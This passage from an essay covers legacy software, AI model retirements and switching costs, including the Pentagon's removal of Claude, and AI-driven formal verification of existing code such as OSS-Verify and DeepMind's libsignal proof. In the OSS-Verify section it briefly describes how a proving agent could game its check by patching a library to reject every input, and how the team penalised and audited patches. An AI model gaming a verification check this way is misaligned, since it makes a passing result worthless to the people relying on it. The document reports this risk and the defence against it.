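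Android is also an unusually favourable case, because Google has many people looking for flaws and a way to send out repairs. If a factory controller with the same 1,000 flaws is never updated, it will still have all of them after eight years, even if the maintainers of its software have fixed 750 by then. It may even be in more danger than before, because attackers can find those 750 flaws by studying the published fixes. Several of the old federal systems have a version of this problem. One agency told GAO that some of its system's components couldn't receive software updates, so it keeps the system off the internet and the agency's own network, which helps as long as nobody needs to connect it.

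AI tools also make the formula less reliable, because they find old flaws faster than people used to. If they cut the half-life from four years to one, maintained software falls from 1,000 flaws to 250 in two years instead of eight, provided that its maintainers can write 750 fixes in that time. The same tools give attackers the same list of flaws in the controller six years earlier. The starting number may also be wrong. If AI tools can find another 1,000 flaws that the older methods would never have found, the software really started with 2,000, and its good record reflected how people had searched.

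### The year-2000 repair

Organisations have changed entrenched code by a deadline before. Many twentieth-century programs stored years as two digits to save space. In 1999, such a program could subtract 65 from 99 to find that somebody born in 1965 turned 34 that year. In 2000, it would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65.

Programmers had two main ways to fix dates stored with two-digit years. They could store four digits, which meant changing the data and every program that used it. Or they could keep the two digits and add a rule, for example that 00 to 49 meant the 2000s and 50 to 99 the 1900s. The rule was usually cheaper because the stored data stayed the same, but it only postponed the problem. Under the rule in this example, dates go wrong again in 2050.

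Several things made the Y2K repair possible. Everyone had the same deadline, and no agency could postpone it because its funding was late. The requirement was short and nearly the same in every program, so programmers could use tools to search for dates. Many people who knew the systems were still at work. Owners also stood to lose a lot themselves, since a bank that couldn't calculate interest in January would be in trouble immediately. For such an owner, the repair was worth nearly as much as the whole system and cost far less than replacing it. People still argue about how much of the spending was necessary, because some countries that prepared less also had few serious failures.

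Some organisations used the deadline as a reason to buy new systems, but many kept the old ones. Nine of the 11 systems on the 2025 federal list were in service before 2000. Their owners had to repair them or check that they would handle the new dates, and still use them. The case is therefore much better evidence that a narrow guarantee can be added to old code than that a deadline clears old code away.

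Security flaws lack most of these advantages. Buffer errors will not all cause failures on a single date, and much of the damage may fall on other people. A government can set a deadline for fixing the flaws, but it can also extend that deadline, whereas nobody could postpone the end of 1999.

### COBOL and AI translation

AI models can now explain what COBOL code does and translate it into newer languages. This could ease one of the main obstacles to replacement, the loss of knowledge about how old systems work. But there is little public evidence so far that these tools have led operators to retire any large critical system sooner.

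The agencies' explanations to GAO suggest why. Agriculture was waiting for funding, for a contract and for its leaders to confirm a plan. The date for the clinical system depends partly on how many tribal and urban Indian health organisations take part. The Treasury was still analysing what to do about one of its two tax systems, and its plans for the other ran to 2029 with no final date. None of these agencies blamed the difficulty of translating code. If a replacement takes ten years and programmers spend three of them rewriting the program, it would still take seven years even if AI did the rewriting overnight.

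These explanations date from 2024 and 2025, and AI models have improved a lot since. Better models might also shorten testing, or help an agency work out what it needs before it signs a contract. But someone still has to show that the new program pays the same benefits and collects the same taxes as the old one, including in undocumented edge cases. For a system without good tests, producing that evidence may take longer than translating the code.

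## How AI models and agents become hard to replace

The old tax and air traffic systems in government inventories have lasted for decades, but a commercial AI model may last less than two years. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and scheduled its shutdown for 11 December 2026. These short lifetimes don't mean that AI systems are easy to replace, because customers also depend on things other than the model, and those can last much longer.

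Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent, meaning a model that can act through other software, to read claims, look up policies and propose payments. The insurer depends on one model if the agent works well only with that model. It depends on one supplier if it can switch fairly easily to that supplier's next model but can't switch to a competitor's. It depends on AI in general if it no longer employs enough people to handle the claims, even if it can easily switch models.

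### What has to change in a switch

The insurer's staff write prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives with each claim. They adjust the wording until the model handles awkward cases correctly, so the prompts come to fit the way that model behaves. They also build a test suite from past claims with known correct answers. These tests will work with any model, but if staff added tests mainly for mistakes the old model made, the suite may miss the mistakes a new model makes.

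Some customers also pay for fine-tuning, which is further training of a model on their own examples. They usually can't move the result to another model, but they can reuse the examples if they kept them. Similarly, if the insurer keeps the agent's notes on past claims in its own database, the next agent can read them, but the insurer has to export and convert notes kept in a supplier's service.

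The work therefore depends on what the insurer is giving up:

| Item | New model, same supplier | New supplier | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tests | Retest and adjust | Retest, perhaps rewrite | Write instructions for people |
| Connections to other software | Mostly keep | Rebuild some | Give people access |
| Stored notes and data | Mostly keep | Export and convert | Make readable for people |
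| Fine-tuning | Repeat | Repeat, if the supplier offers it | Drop |
| Contract | Keep | Negotiate | End |
| Security approval | May need renewing | Obtain | Drop |
| Staff | Learn the new model's errors | Learn new errors and new tools | Hire or retrain |

Hiring and training enough people to handle every claim could easily cost more than everything else in the table, even though the last column seems to involve little work for the software engineers.

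### When suppliers retire a model

When a provider retires a model, every remaining customer has to switch by the same date. OpenAI gave six months' notice for the shutdown of GPT-5, o3 and four related models, its usual period for generally available models, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). From the day of the shutdown, requests for GPT-5 return errors and customers' fine-tuned versions stop working.

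Changing the model's name fixes most programs, but TecAdmin lists some exceptions. Two of the replacement models lack GPT-5's "minimal" setting for how much reasoning to do. GPT-6.1 Terra, the recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini, can use tools only through a particular OpenAI interface, so some programs need new code.

The forced switch also changes the price of running the agent. Suppose the insurer's agent reads 100 million tokens (fragments of words) a day and writes 10 million. At OpenAI's list prices on 1 December, that would cost $45 a day with GPT-5 mini, $150 with Terra and $15 with GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model. Switching to Luna might save the insurer money, but the insurer has to test Luna on its own claims to find out whether the model is good enough.

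Customers who test a replacement model early may find that the recommended replacement later changes. In mid-November, OpenAI's list of replacements for this group of models included GPT-6.1 Sol, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). By the start of December, OpenAI recommended GPT-6.2 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5. OpenAI also set 30 November as the retirement date for its Agent Builder and Evals dashboard, so customers who used them to build or test agents had to replace these tools at about the same time as the models.

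Google instead planned to send requests for two of its Gemini 2.5 models to newer models automatically from 1 December 2026. The customer's program keeps running, but its answers, speed and cost can change. This is convenient for a hobbyist but more worrying for the insurer, whose agent may start treating some claims differently even though nobody at the company has changed anything.

These retirements count against the pessimist's first premise. A customer that has to change models every year or two has a reason to keep its tests up to date and to store the model's name in one place, as TecAdmin advises. Forced migrations may be annoying, and TecAdmin points out that a customer can avoid them by running an open model on its own server. But that customer can then leave the model in place for twenty years, as the operators of dams and power plants have left their controllers, while a customer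 that rents can't keep using a model its supplier has retired.

### Cursor's eleven weeks

Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers choose among AI models from several suppliers. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to the editor, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. It explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, eleven weeks. It also said it would not supply future models before the cut-off.

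OpenAI never cut off access. It extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. The agreement includes OpenAI's most capable model family, Astra, and stronger protections on how customers use the models and their outputs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). Neither company disclosed the financial terms, as Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) noted.

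So the case can't show what would have broken, but it does show that Cursor had little at stake. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He had a reason to play down the loss, but the affected programmers had alternatives. They could have stayed in Cursor and paid OpenAI through their own accounts, or picked another model. Within days, Anthropic was offering more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

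The case also shows that a supplier can end a relationship for reasons unrelated to the product's quality. IDC (2026) expected the dispute to push coding tools to integrate each model more tightly with its harness, the software around a model that gives it files, tools and instructions. IDC wrote before the reversal, and the new agreement goes against its forecast, since Grok Build still offers other companies' models. But the tool's owner now sells a competing model under the same brand, so whether the tool keeps offering those models depends on an agreement that can presumably end as the last one nearly did.

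### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense did switch away from Claude. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the department's requirements for classified networks, and for a long time Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on them. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. After talks broke down, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase out existing deployments, according to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that the department would label the company a supply-chain risk.

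Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that the model itself could be swapped in minutes. A source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosted Claude on the secure networks, told the magazine the swap was simple. But the department also had to disconnect Claude from each place where staff used it and get security approval for its replacement. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

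Palantir's developers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build prompts and workflows in Maven, a platform for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. Palantir therefore had to rebuild parts of Maven as well as replace Claude, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

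The department took a little over seven months. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, more than a month after the August deadline, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. People familiar with the matter said Claude was still in use the week before, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

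It is unclear how much of the seven months the technical work needed. Kahn took the delay as evidence that such systems are "not just plug and play", and blamed it on Claude's deep integration into Maven. But Michael had said in September that the Maven work moved "months ago". They could both be right if the last tenth of the work lay outside Maven. Michael also had a reason to make the transition sound smooth, because he had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic.

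Some of the delay was deliberate. A war with Iran began the day after the order, and some staff kept using the tool they trusted. Others moved slowly because they expected the government and Anthropic to settle. They had less reason to wait after 25 September, when a federal appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation by two votes to one, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Ten days later the department announced that it had finished. A more hurried customer might have finished sooner, and one with less money or fewer eager suppliers might have taken much longer.

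Most of the reported damage was lost productivity. One official told Air Force Times that staff were using Excel to do by hand some data queries that Claude used to do. The effect on how well users catch errors is harder to measure. Users learn through trial and error which of a model's answers need checking, and Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

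The replacements may not be worse than Claude. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok faster than both. An unnamed official, however, told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. That complaint was mostly about GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, which didn't allow users to build agents or connect a model to their inbox, restrictions that a better model wouldn't remove.

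The department could return to Excel partly because it had used Claude for less than two years, so plenty of people still knew the old way of working. That will change if AI keeps doing the work. Another official at the same conference told Vincent that staff had to run a product through AI at least once before bringing it to the office for review. After ten years under a rule like that, a department could be free to change suppliers and still have very few people who could do the work without AI.

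### How often customers switch by choice

Customers have had plenty of reasons to change models. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, counts 17 changes in the capability lead from February 2024 through June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. Hardly any customer could follow every change, and most wouldn't notice the difference on routine work. Still, no supplier led long enough for its customers to stop considering the others.

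Survey evidence suggests that companies often change models but rarely change suppliers. *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Menlo Ventures, 2025) reported that 66 per cent of surveyed customers had moved to a newer model from the same supplier in the past year, 23 per cent had made no change, and 11 per cent had changed supplier. If 11 per cent left every year, a supplier would lose half of its customers in about six years. That is slow for such a young market, but faster than governments replace their tax systems. Menlo Ventures is a large investor in Anthropic, so it isn't a neutral source on customer loyalty.

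Customers may stay because they are satisfied, so a low rate of switching doesn't prove that switching is hard. Many companies also use several suppliers and can move work between them without ending a contract. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that 37 per cent of companies used five or more models, up from 29 per cent a year earlier. It also found that switching was getting harder as companies built agents, because changing the model can disrupt a multi-step task even if each step changes only slightly.

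Large customers with their own tools can move away from a supplier for ordinary commercial reasons. Punto Informatico's *Claude di Anthropic non viene più usato dal Pentagono* relays a report by The Information that managers at Meta and Microsoft told staff to use Claude less and in-house tools more to save money. Both companies were reducing their dependence on a supplier while still using AI for the work.

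The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore supports the pessimist's first premise much more strongly for the work AI does and the software around the model than for the model itself. But this evidence covers only a few years, during which suppliers were competing hard for customers. Farrell and Klemperer's account of switching costs predicts that vendors will offer low prices and generous terms at this stage and use their power later.

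### Guarantees that end with the model

Frequent model changes make some guarantees less valuable. If researchers managed to prove a narrow property of one model's behaviour, the proof would depend on the weights, the numbers that training produced in that model. A new model has different weights, so the researchers would have to attempt the proof again, and it might fail. Similarly, when Google sends a customer's requests to a newer model, the customer's earlier tests provide little evidence about its answers.

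Suppose a guarantee about the model in the insurer's agent is worth $1.2 million a year. If the model stays available for 16 months, as GPT-5 did, the guarantee is worth at most $1.6 million. If the proof takes six months to produce, the guarantee is useful for only ten months and is worth $1 million. The proof therefore has to be both cheap and quick to produce, and the insurer would have to pay for another one with each new model.

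The insurer could instead pay for a proof that a separate program enforces its payment limits. That proof doesn't depend on the model, so it still holds when the insurer changes models or suppliers. A guarantee worth the same $1.2 million a year would be worth $12 million over ten years, before discounting. The guarantee assumes that the agent has no other way to make a payment, and somebody has to check this again whenever a new supplier's tools add connections.

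A guarantee that arrives late can therefore still be useful if the workflow lasts. The insurer may keep the same payment system and limits through five or six models, and a program that enforces those limits will remain useful throughout. If each supplier's agent came with its own way of making payments, the insurer would have to replace that program along with the agent.

### The code that stays behind

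Code written by a model stays in use after the model is shut down. Shutting down GPT-5 doesn't remove the code that programmers accepted from it, and the Pentagon's developers had used Claude Code widely before the order to stop using it. A company that wanted to remove such code would first have to find it, and many don't record which lines a model wrote.

Companies publish the overall share of their code that AI writes, but outsiders can't easily check these figures. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. AI models have improved greatly since, so the figure is a better guide to early use than to current practice. Companies also count AI-written code differently. One may count every line that an autocomplete tool finished, while another may count only the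 changes that an agent wrote from start to finish.

AI's share of new code is also larger than its share of all code in service. Suppose a company has 100 million lines and adds 10 million a year, half of them written by AI. After one year, AI has written 5 million of 110 million lines, or under 5 per cent. If the company deletes nothing, that share reaches 17 per cent after five years. The old code is still the larger problem at that point, but the company will probably keep the 25 million AI-written lines for a long time.

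These shares don't measure how long the flaws in AI-written code survive, but the decay formula for old flaws can help us think about it. In the earlier example, a program with a four-year half-life and 160 new flaws a year stayed at about 1,000 flaws. If AI doubles the amount of new code without changing the number of flaws per line, the program gains 320 flaws a year and the total settles at about 2,000. But if AI tools also find flaws faster and cut the half-life to two years, engineers remove about 29 per cent a year and the total settles at about 1,100. AI could therefore double the amount of new code and leave the program with only about 10 per cent more flaws than before, as long as the maintainers keep up with the repairs.

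AI-written code can also make the insurer more dependent on AI. If no employee has ever understood how the claims software works, the insurer will need an AI model to change it. Any supplier's model can read the code, so the insurer isn't tied to the company whose model wrote it. But the insurer will have to trust the model's explanation of what the software does, unless it can check that explanation independently.

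## Proving code that is already in use

A company that no longer understands its own software could still, in principle, prove things about it. Because the code would stay in place, K in the water company's decision would fall to little more than the cost of installing any repairs the proof showed were needed.

Affordable proof has come too late for most software written before 2026 to be proved as it was written, so the pessimistic case now depends heavily on proofs being expensive to add later. Older projects such as seL4 and CompCert offer little evidence about such retrofits, because their teams wrote the programs with a proof in mind. In the autumn of 2026, several teams reported using AI agents to prove programs that already existed.

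### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A proof needs a specification, and hardly any existing library has one. OSS-Verify, a joint project of Anthropic and the verification company Theorem, uses the library's tests instead. Many open-source libraries come with a fuzz test, a short program that takes a string of bytes and feeds it to the library. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs these tests continuously on generated inputs. OSS-Verify turns the same test into a claim about every input up to a set size.

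Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the steps:

1. A compiler turns the library and its fuzz test into one self-contained program for RISC-V, an open processor design.
2. The compiler also adds checks that stop the program when it touches memory it shouldn't, or does something that the C language leaves undefined. Without them, a bad write could quietly corrupt data, and a proof that the program never crashes would miss it.
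3. Other software combines the program with mathematical models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the specification. For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program must finish normally, however the modelled operating system responds and wherever it places the program in memory.
4. Claude writes a proof of this in Rocq.
5. Rocq's checker goes over the proof. If Claude finds a real bug along the way, it patches the library, and the process starts again with the patched program.

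An agent could exploit the last step by "repairing" a library so that it rejects every input and therefore never crashes. The team therefore penalised the agent for patches, gave it extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited all the patches.

Claude's proofs of 239 fuzz tests, from 123 libraries, come to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Nobody has to read the proofs, but people do have to trust the fuzz test, the theorem, the models of the processor and of Linux, Rocq, and the computer Rocq runs on.

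The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which had gone undetected for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). One was in an image decoder and appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, RBC-Ukraine reports. A fuzzer would be unlikely to find that bug because it mostly tries small inputs, which run faster. Another bug could make libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files, write past the end of a buffer. OSS-Fuzz had already been testing these libraries, so the bugs are good evidence that the proofs can catch errors that testing misses.

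Some fuzz tests check for more than crashes. A test for a compression library may compress the input, decompress it and stop with an error if the result differs from the original. The proof then also shows that decompression restores the original input. In one case, Claude went beyond the tests and proved that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel meets the published zlib standard, according to OpenNET.

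The guarantees cover only programs that run as a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time) and don't load other libraries while running. They also concern a RISC-V build with extra checks, while most phones, laptops and servers run Arm or x86 builds without them. The result should carry over if the source code is the same and the compiler is correct. But some libraries contain hand-tuned code for particular processors, and a RISC-V build leaves that code out. The checks can also miss some memory errors, such as a write that runs from one field of a data structure into the next.

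### When a proved library still has a bug

Lim and colleagues' more basic objection is that a fuzz test usually makes one fixed series of calls to the library, so the proof covers only that way of using it. Other programs may use the library differently.

They illustrate this with a small library that reads a stream of data in chunks. A program opens the stream and repeatedly requests bytes until none are left. Before copying anything, the read function should cap each request at the number of bytes remaining, but it mistakenly caps it at the total size of the stream.

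On the first read, the stream's total size equals the number of bytes left, so nothing goes wrong. But suppose the stream holds 64 bytes and the program asks for 40 bytes twice. After the first read, 24 bytes are left. The function checks the second request against 64 rather than 24, so it copies all 40 bytes, and the last 16 come from memory beyond the end of the stream. The library's fuzz test opens a stream, reads once and closes it. OSS-Verify can therefore prove that the test never crashes on any input up to 64 MB, even though an ordinary program can trigger the bug.

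The gap looks large in practice. In 29 of the libraries with public OSS-Verify proofs, Lim and colleagues found that the fuzz tests call an average of 22.1 per cent of the functions a library offers to other programs. The figure is 58 per cent for zlib but only 6.5 per cent for cJSON, which reads a common data format. These percentages may exaggerate the problem, since a library's functions often share code internally. Fuzz tests also tend to concentrate on the functions that read outside data, which attackers can reach most easily. Still, users who see a library labelled "verified" will probably assume that the verification covers more than a fifth of its functions.

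The proposed remedy is a different kind of test, which Lim and colleagues call a verification harness. It treats its input as a list of instructions, such as "open a stream", "read 40 bytes" and "close the stream". Different inputs produce different series of calls, so a proof about every input covers every series the harness can produce. The harness skips illegal steps, such as reading from a closed stream, because a crash there would be due to a bug in the calling program.

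AI agents work out which steps are legal from the library's code and documentation. One agent writes the harness while another writes rules for the order of calls. The rules are in temporal logic, a notation for what may happen when. For example, ¬read W open means that no read happens before the first open. The agents then check that the harness follows these rules. The finished harnesses call 89.3 per cent of the functions on average.

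The harness is a specification, so mistakes in it matter. The paper's sample harness has a 64-byte buffer but requests at most 63 bytes, so it leaves out the full 64-byte read that the original fuzz test makes. It also closes any open stream before opening another, so it would miss a bug that appears only with two streams open at once. Both gaps are easy to close, but someone has to read the harness carefully to notice them. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two widely used encryption libraries, because each offers more than 2,000 functions and a harness for all of them would be too large to review properly.

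Lim and colleagues have published the harnesses as challenges for other researchers to prove. These proofs will be harder than OSS-Verify's, because the series of calls can be of any length and the library's state carries over from one call to the next. As with the square-root program, the prover needs an invariant, which in the stream example is that the current position never goes past the end of the stream. The faulty library breaks this invariant on the second read, when the position reaches 80 in a stream of 64 bytes, so trying to prove it exposes the bug. Real libraries need much more complicated invariants. The harnesses are already useful without proofs, because running them as ordinary fuzz tests turned up new bugs.

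### Signal's encryption code

Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code on 10 November 2026. It starts from a specification of what the software is for. The team applied it to libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers worked with AI models to state Signal's security goals mathematically, and human experts reviewed every statement.

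The AI agents also wrote a mathematical description of how an Arm processor and a Linux process behave. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, they then wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol and another 5.3 million to show that the compiled program behaves as specified. Libnanews' *Signal* explains that the proofs depend on some 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions that people have to trust. The project took four weeks.

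The proof covers two main parts of the protocol. One lets two people agree on a shared secret even if one of them is offline. The other keeps changing the keys during a conversation, so someone who steals one key can't read earlier messages and, under certain conditions, can't read later ones for long. The proof assumes that the low-level cryptographic components work as intended. It doesn't cover the rest of the Signal app, and Tom's Hardware points out that it probably wouldn't reveal code added to the app to copy messages.

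The team also tested whether its specification was strong enough to catch real faults. It put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of libsignal, and the agents proved that both versions were insecure. This check is useful because a specification that left out an important requirement, like the square-root specification without its second half, might have let a faulty version pass. But the test was small, covering only two bugs that the researchers already knew about.

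The researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they verified, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. Earlier work also helped them. Bhargavan (2025), in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, writes that his company, Cryspen, helped Signal analyse and improve its method for agreeing on a secret after the method was published in 2023. Cryspen later worked on a new part of the key-changing system from the start of its design. An old payroll program won't have such careful descriptions of what it should do.

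Even with that head start, DeepMind's researchers spent most of their effort on specifications. Lim and colleagues separately reached the same conclusion as they did, that once proofs are cheap, the hard part is deciding what to prove. This partly supports Dickson's 2024 argument that describing a requirement would be harder than proving that a system meets it, although he was talking about the physical world and both groups were describing software.

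Signal Shot, another project to verify Signal's software, works from the source code. It uses Lean and Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust programs into Lean. According to slides from the Lean (2026) project, using a proof assistant to generate and settle the thousands of small claims in such a proof "has not scaled so far". De Moura, who created Lean, says the developers have built faster automation for this.

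A proof about the source code can apply to the iPhone, Android and desktop versions, but users have to trust the compiler and the translation into Lean. With DeepMind's proof, users don't have to trust the compiler, but the proof covers only one compiled version.

### What the new proofs cost

DeepMind hasn't disclosed what its project cost, and OSS-Verify's spending per library doesn't seem to be public. RBC-Ukraine reports that Anthropic expects better models and reused proofs to make verification much cheaper. Lim and colleagues list the cost of generating proofs among the things that still need to improve.

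*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) gives the best available estimate of what verification costs. It describes using AI agents to prove about 5,100 theorems about cryptographic code, and puts the average cost of verification from scratch at a few dollars per line of Rust. At $3 a line, a library of 10,000 lines would cost $30,000. Klein et al. put seL4 at $362 a line, about 120 times as much.

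That ratio exaggerates the progress somewhat. Cryptographic code is unusually well suited to proof because published standards define exactly what it must compute. The seL4 figure includes designing and writing the kernel, while the newer one probably covers only the use of the AI models, not the researchers' time. The newer cost also varied a lot between algorithms and models. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, at $300,000, it would be a small expense for a library that millions of people use.

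A closer comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, close to the 7,500 lines of C that seL4's proof covered. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that AI agents helped prove the whole xv6 kernel in 102 days, including the time spent developing the method. Even if ten people had worked on it every day, that would be less than three person-years, compared with about 20 for seL4's proof. The project found 11 bugs in xv6. It also found one in the RISC-V model that the proof relies on, which shows that mistakes can survive in the trusted base.

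| Proof | Code | Main property | Lines of proof | Effort | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 7,500 lines of C | The kernel does what its specification describes | 200,000 | About 20 person-years | Compiler, assembly code, boot code, hardware |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | The kernel and programs on it behave as specified | 1.6 million | 102 days | Models of the processor and devices |
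| OSS-Verify | 239 fuzz tests in 123 libraries | No crash on inputs under 64 MB | 180 million | Unclear | Models of the processor and Linux, one thread |
| AlphaProof Code | Core of libsignal | Messages stay secret and authentic | 6.5 million | Four weeks | Low-level cryptography, models of the processor and Linux |

The new proofs are much longer than the old ones. The xv6 proof has about 240 lines per line of code, and seL4's has about 27. Length was a fair guide to cost when experts wrote every line, but it no longer is. But long proofs still take computing power to check. During development of *libshrincs* (2026), a cryptographic library in C with a machine-checked security proof, 64 GB of memory was often enough for only one agent to run Rocq at a time.

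The pessimist's third premise is therefore already weak for small open-source libraries that have good tests or a published standard to meet. A guarantee for such a library may cost less than an engineer's annual salary, and the library's users have to replace only a few faulty lines.

### Code that is still out of reach

Most of the systems in the government inventories are nothing like this, and many are much larger. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, thousands of times as many as xv6. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes a proof about Binder, the part of the kernel that Android apps use to communicate. The proof shows that, for any bytes an app sends, the code for unpacking messages returns either a valid object or an error and never crashes, subject to one assumption about data sizes. This result is worthwhile, but it covers only a small part of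 one driver.

Large systems also do many things at once, which makes proofs harder. If two threads each take 10 steps, the computer can interleave those steps in 184,756 different orders. A real program has too many orders to check one by one, so a proof has to use rules that hold in all of them. The xv6 proof does this for a complete kernel, but nobody has shown that the same method works on a system a thousand times larger.

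OSS-Verify needs the source code so that the compiler can add its checks, which is a problem for closed firmware, the built-in software of devices such as industrial controllers. The operator of a dam may have only the compiled program, and the vendor may have stopped supporting it or gone out of business. In principle, the operator could commission a proof about the compiled program itself, as DeepMind did for libsignal, but DeepMind could also read the source code and the protocol's documentation. The proof would also require a mathematical model of the controller's chip and of the pumps or gates attached to it.

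astrangeattractor explains in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* that verifying existing code requires a precise mathematical account of what the programming language means and software for building proofs about code written in it. Old business software may be written in a language, such as COBOL, that has neither. AI could help create both, but the owner would still need to know what the program should do. A tax agency with no specification might eventually prove that its 59-year-old system never crashes, but it couldn't prove that the system calculates everybody's tax correctly until somebody had written down the rules, including the exceptions that now exist only in the code.

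Affordable verification is therefore first reaching actively maintained open-source code, which its maintainers could already change fairly easily. The most entrenched systems will probably come last. But many newer parts of bank, hospital and government systems use the same open-source libraries as everyone else, so a proof of one library can help every system that uses the version it covers.

### Keeping a proof up to date

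After every change to a program, the new version has no guarantee until someone repairs the proof. Proofs about compiled code need repairs more often, because a new compiler version can rearrange the machine instructions even if the source hasn't changed.

OSS-Verify already handles this to some extent. Each time Claude patches a library, the software generates a new specification and Claude proves the patched program. The maintainers could do the same for every release, but if the $30,000 library puts out six releases a year, proving each one from scratch would cost $180,000 a year. If the agents can reuse nine-tenths of the previous proof and the cost falls in proportion, the yearly cost would be $18,000. Savings on this scale aren't guaranteed, since one small change to seL4 took about a person-year to re-verify. Lower prices for a first proof therefore won't help an active project much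 unless later proofs can reuse most of the work.

Changing a specification can require more proof repairs than changing the code. The *libshrincs* developer maintains one proof that the signature scheme is secure and another that the C code implements it. A change to the C code may affect only the second proof, but a change to the specification that both proofs use may require repairs to both.

The proof software changes too. The move from Lean 3 to Lean 4 was so disruptive that Lean's users built a tool to help convert their projects. A team can keep an old version of the checker to confirm an old proof, but will eventually have to convert the proof to combine it with newer work. AI agents may make conversion much easier. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that a team using several coding agents in parallel moved Leroy's CompCert compiler from Coq to Lean in six weeks. The original took about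 three person-years, although the agents started from a finished proof.

Maintainers who rely on AI to maintain proofs may also become dependent on its supplier. The developer of *libshrincs* warns that no production cryptographic library should need a particular company's model to maintain its proofs, but hasn't yet tested whether open models can maintain them. But the danger is smaller than for the insurer's claims agent. If the supplier retires its model, the existing proofs still hold, and the maintainers can accept repairs from any other model because the checker will reject a bad repair.

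Proofs take the least work to maintain when the software rarely changes. If someone managed to prove the program in a dam controller correct, and neither the program nor the hardware changed for twenty years, the proof would need no repairs in that time.

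## Translating old code into a safer language

Maintainers who verify C code in place have to repair the proof for each new release. They could instead translate the code into Rust, whose compiler checks memory safety every time anyone builds the program. That guarantee is weaker than a proof, but it needs no specification. Translation would also remove many vulnerabilities, since roughly 70 per cent of those reported in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows involve memory-safety flaws, according to Wallach.

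People used to dismiss translating entire codebases as too expensive. If AI can do most of the work, the other costs of switching (K in the water company's decision) could fall along with the cost of proof.

### What translation guarantees

*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) explains that Rust fully guarantees memory safety only if neither the translated program nor any library it uses contains "unsafe" code. Hardly any real program fully meets this condition, because Rust's standard library contains unsafe code that users have to trust.

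The Rust compiler never compares the translation with the original C program, so a translation that compiles may still behave differently. If the original calculates a tax wrongly, a faithful translation will repeat the mistake.

People don't always want a translated program to behave like the original. Wallach gives the example of a short C program that checks a password by copying the user's input into an eight-byte buffer, close to a variable that records whether the password was right. A long wrong password overflows into that variable and lets the user in. Google's Gemini model translated the program into Rust that has no fixed buffer to overflow and rejects long wrong passwords.

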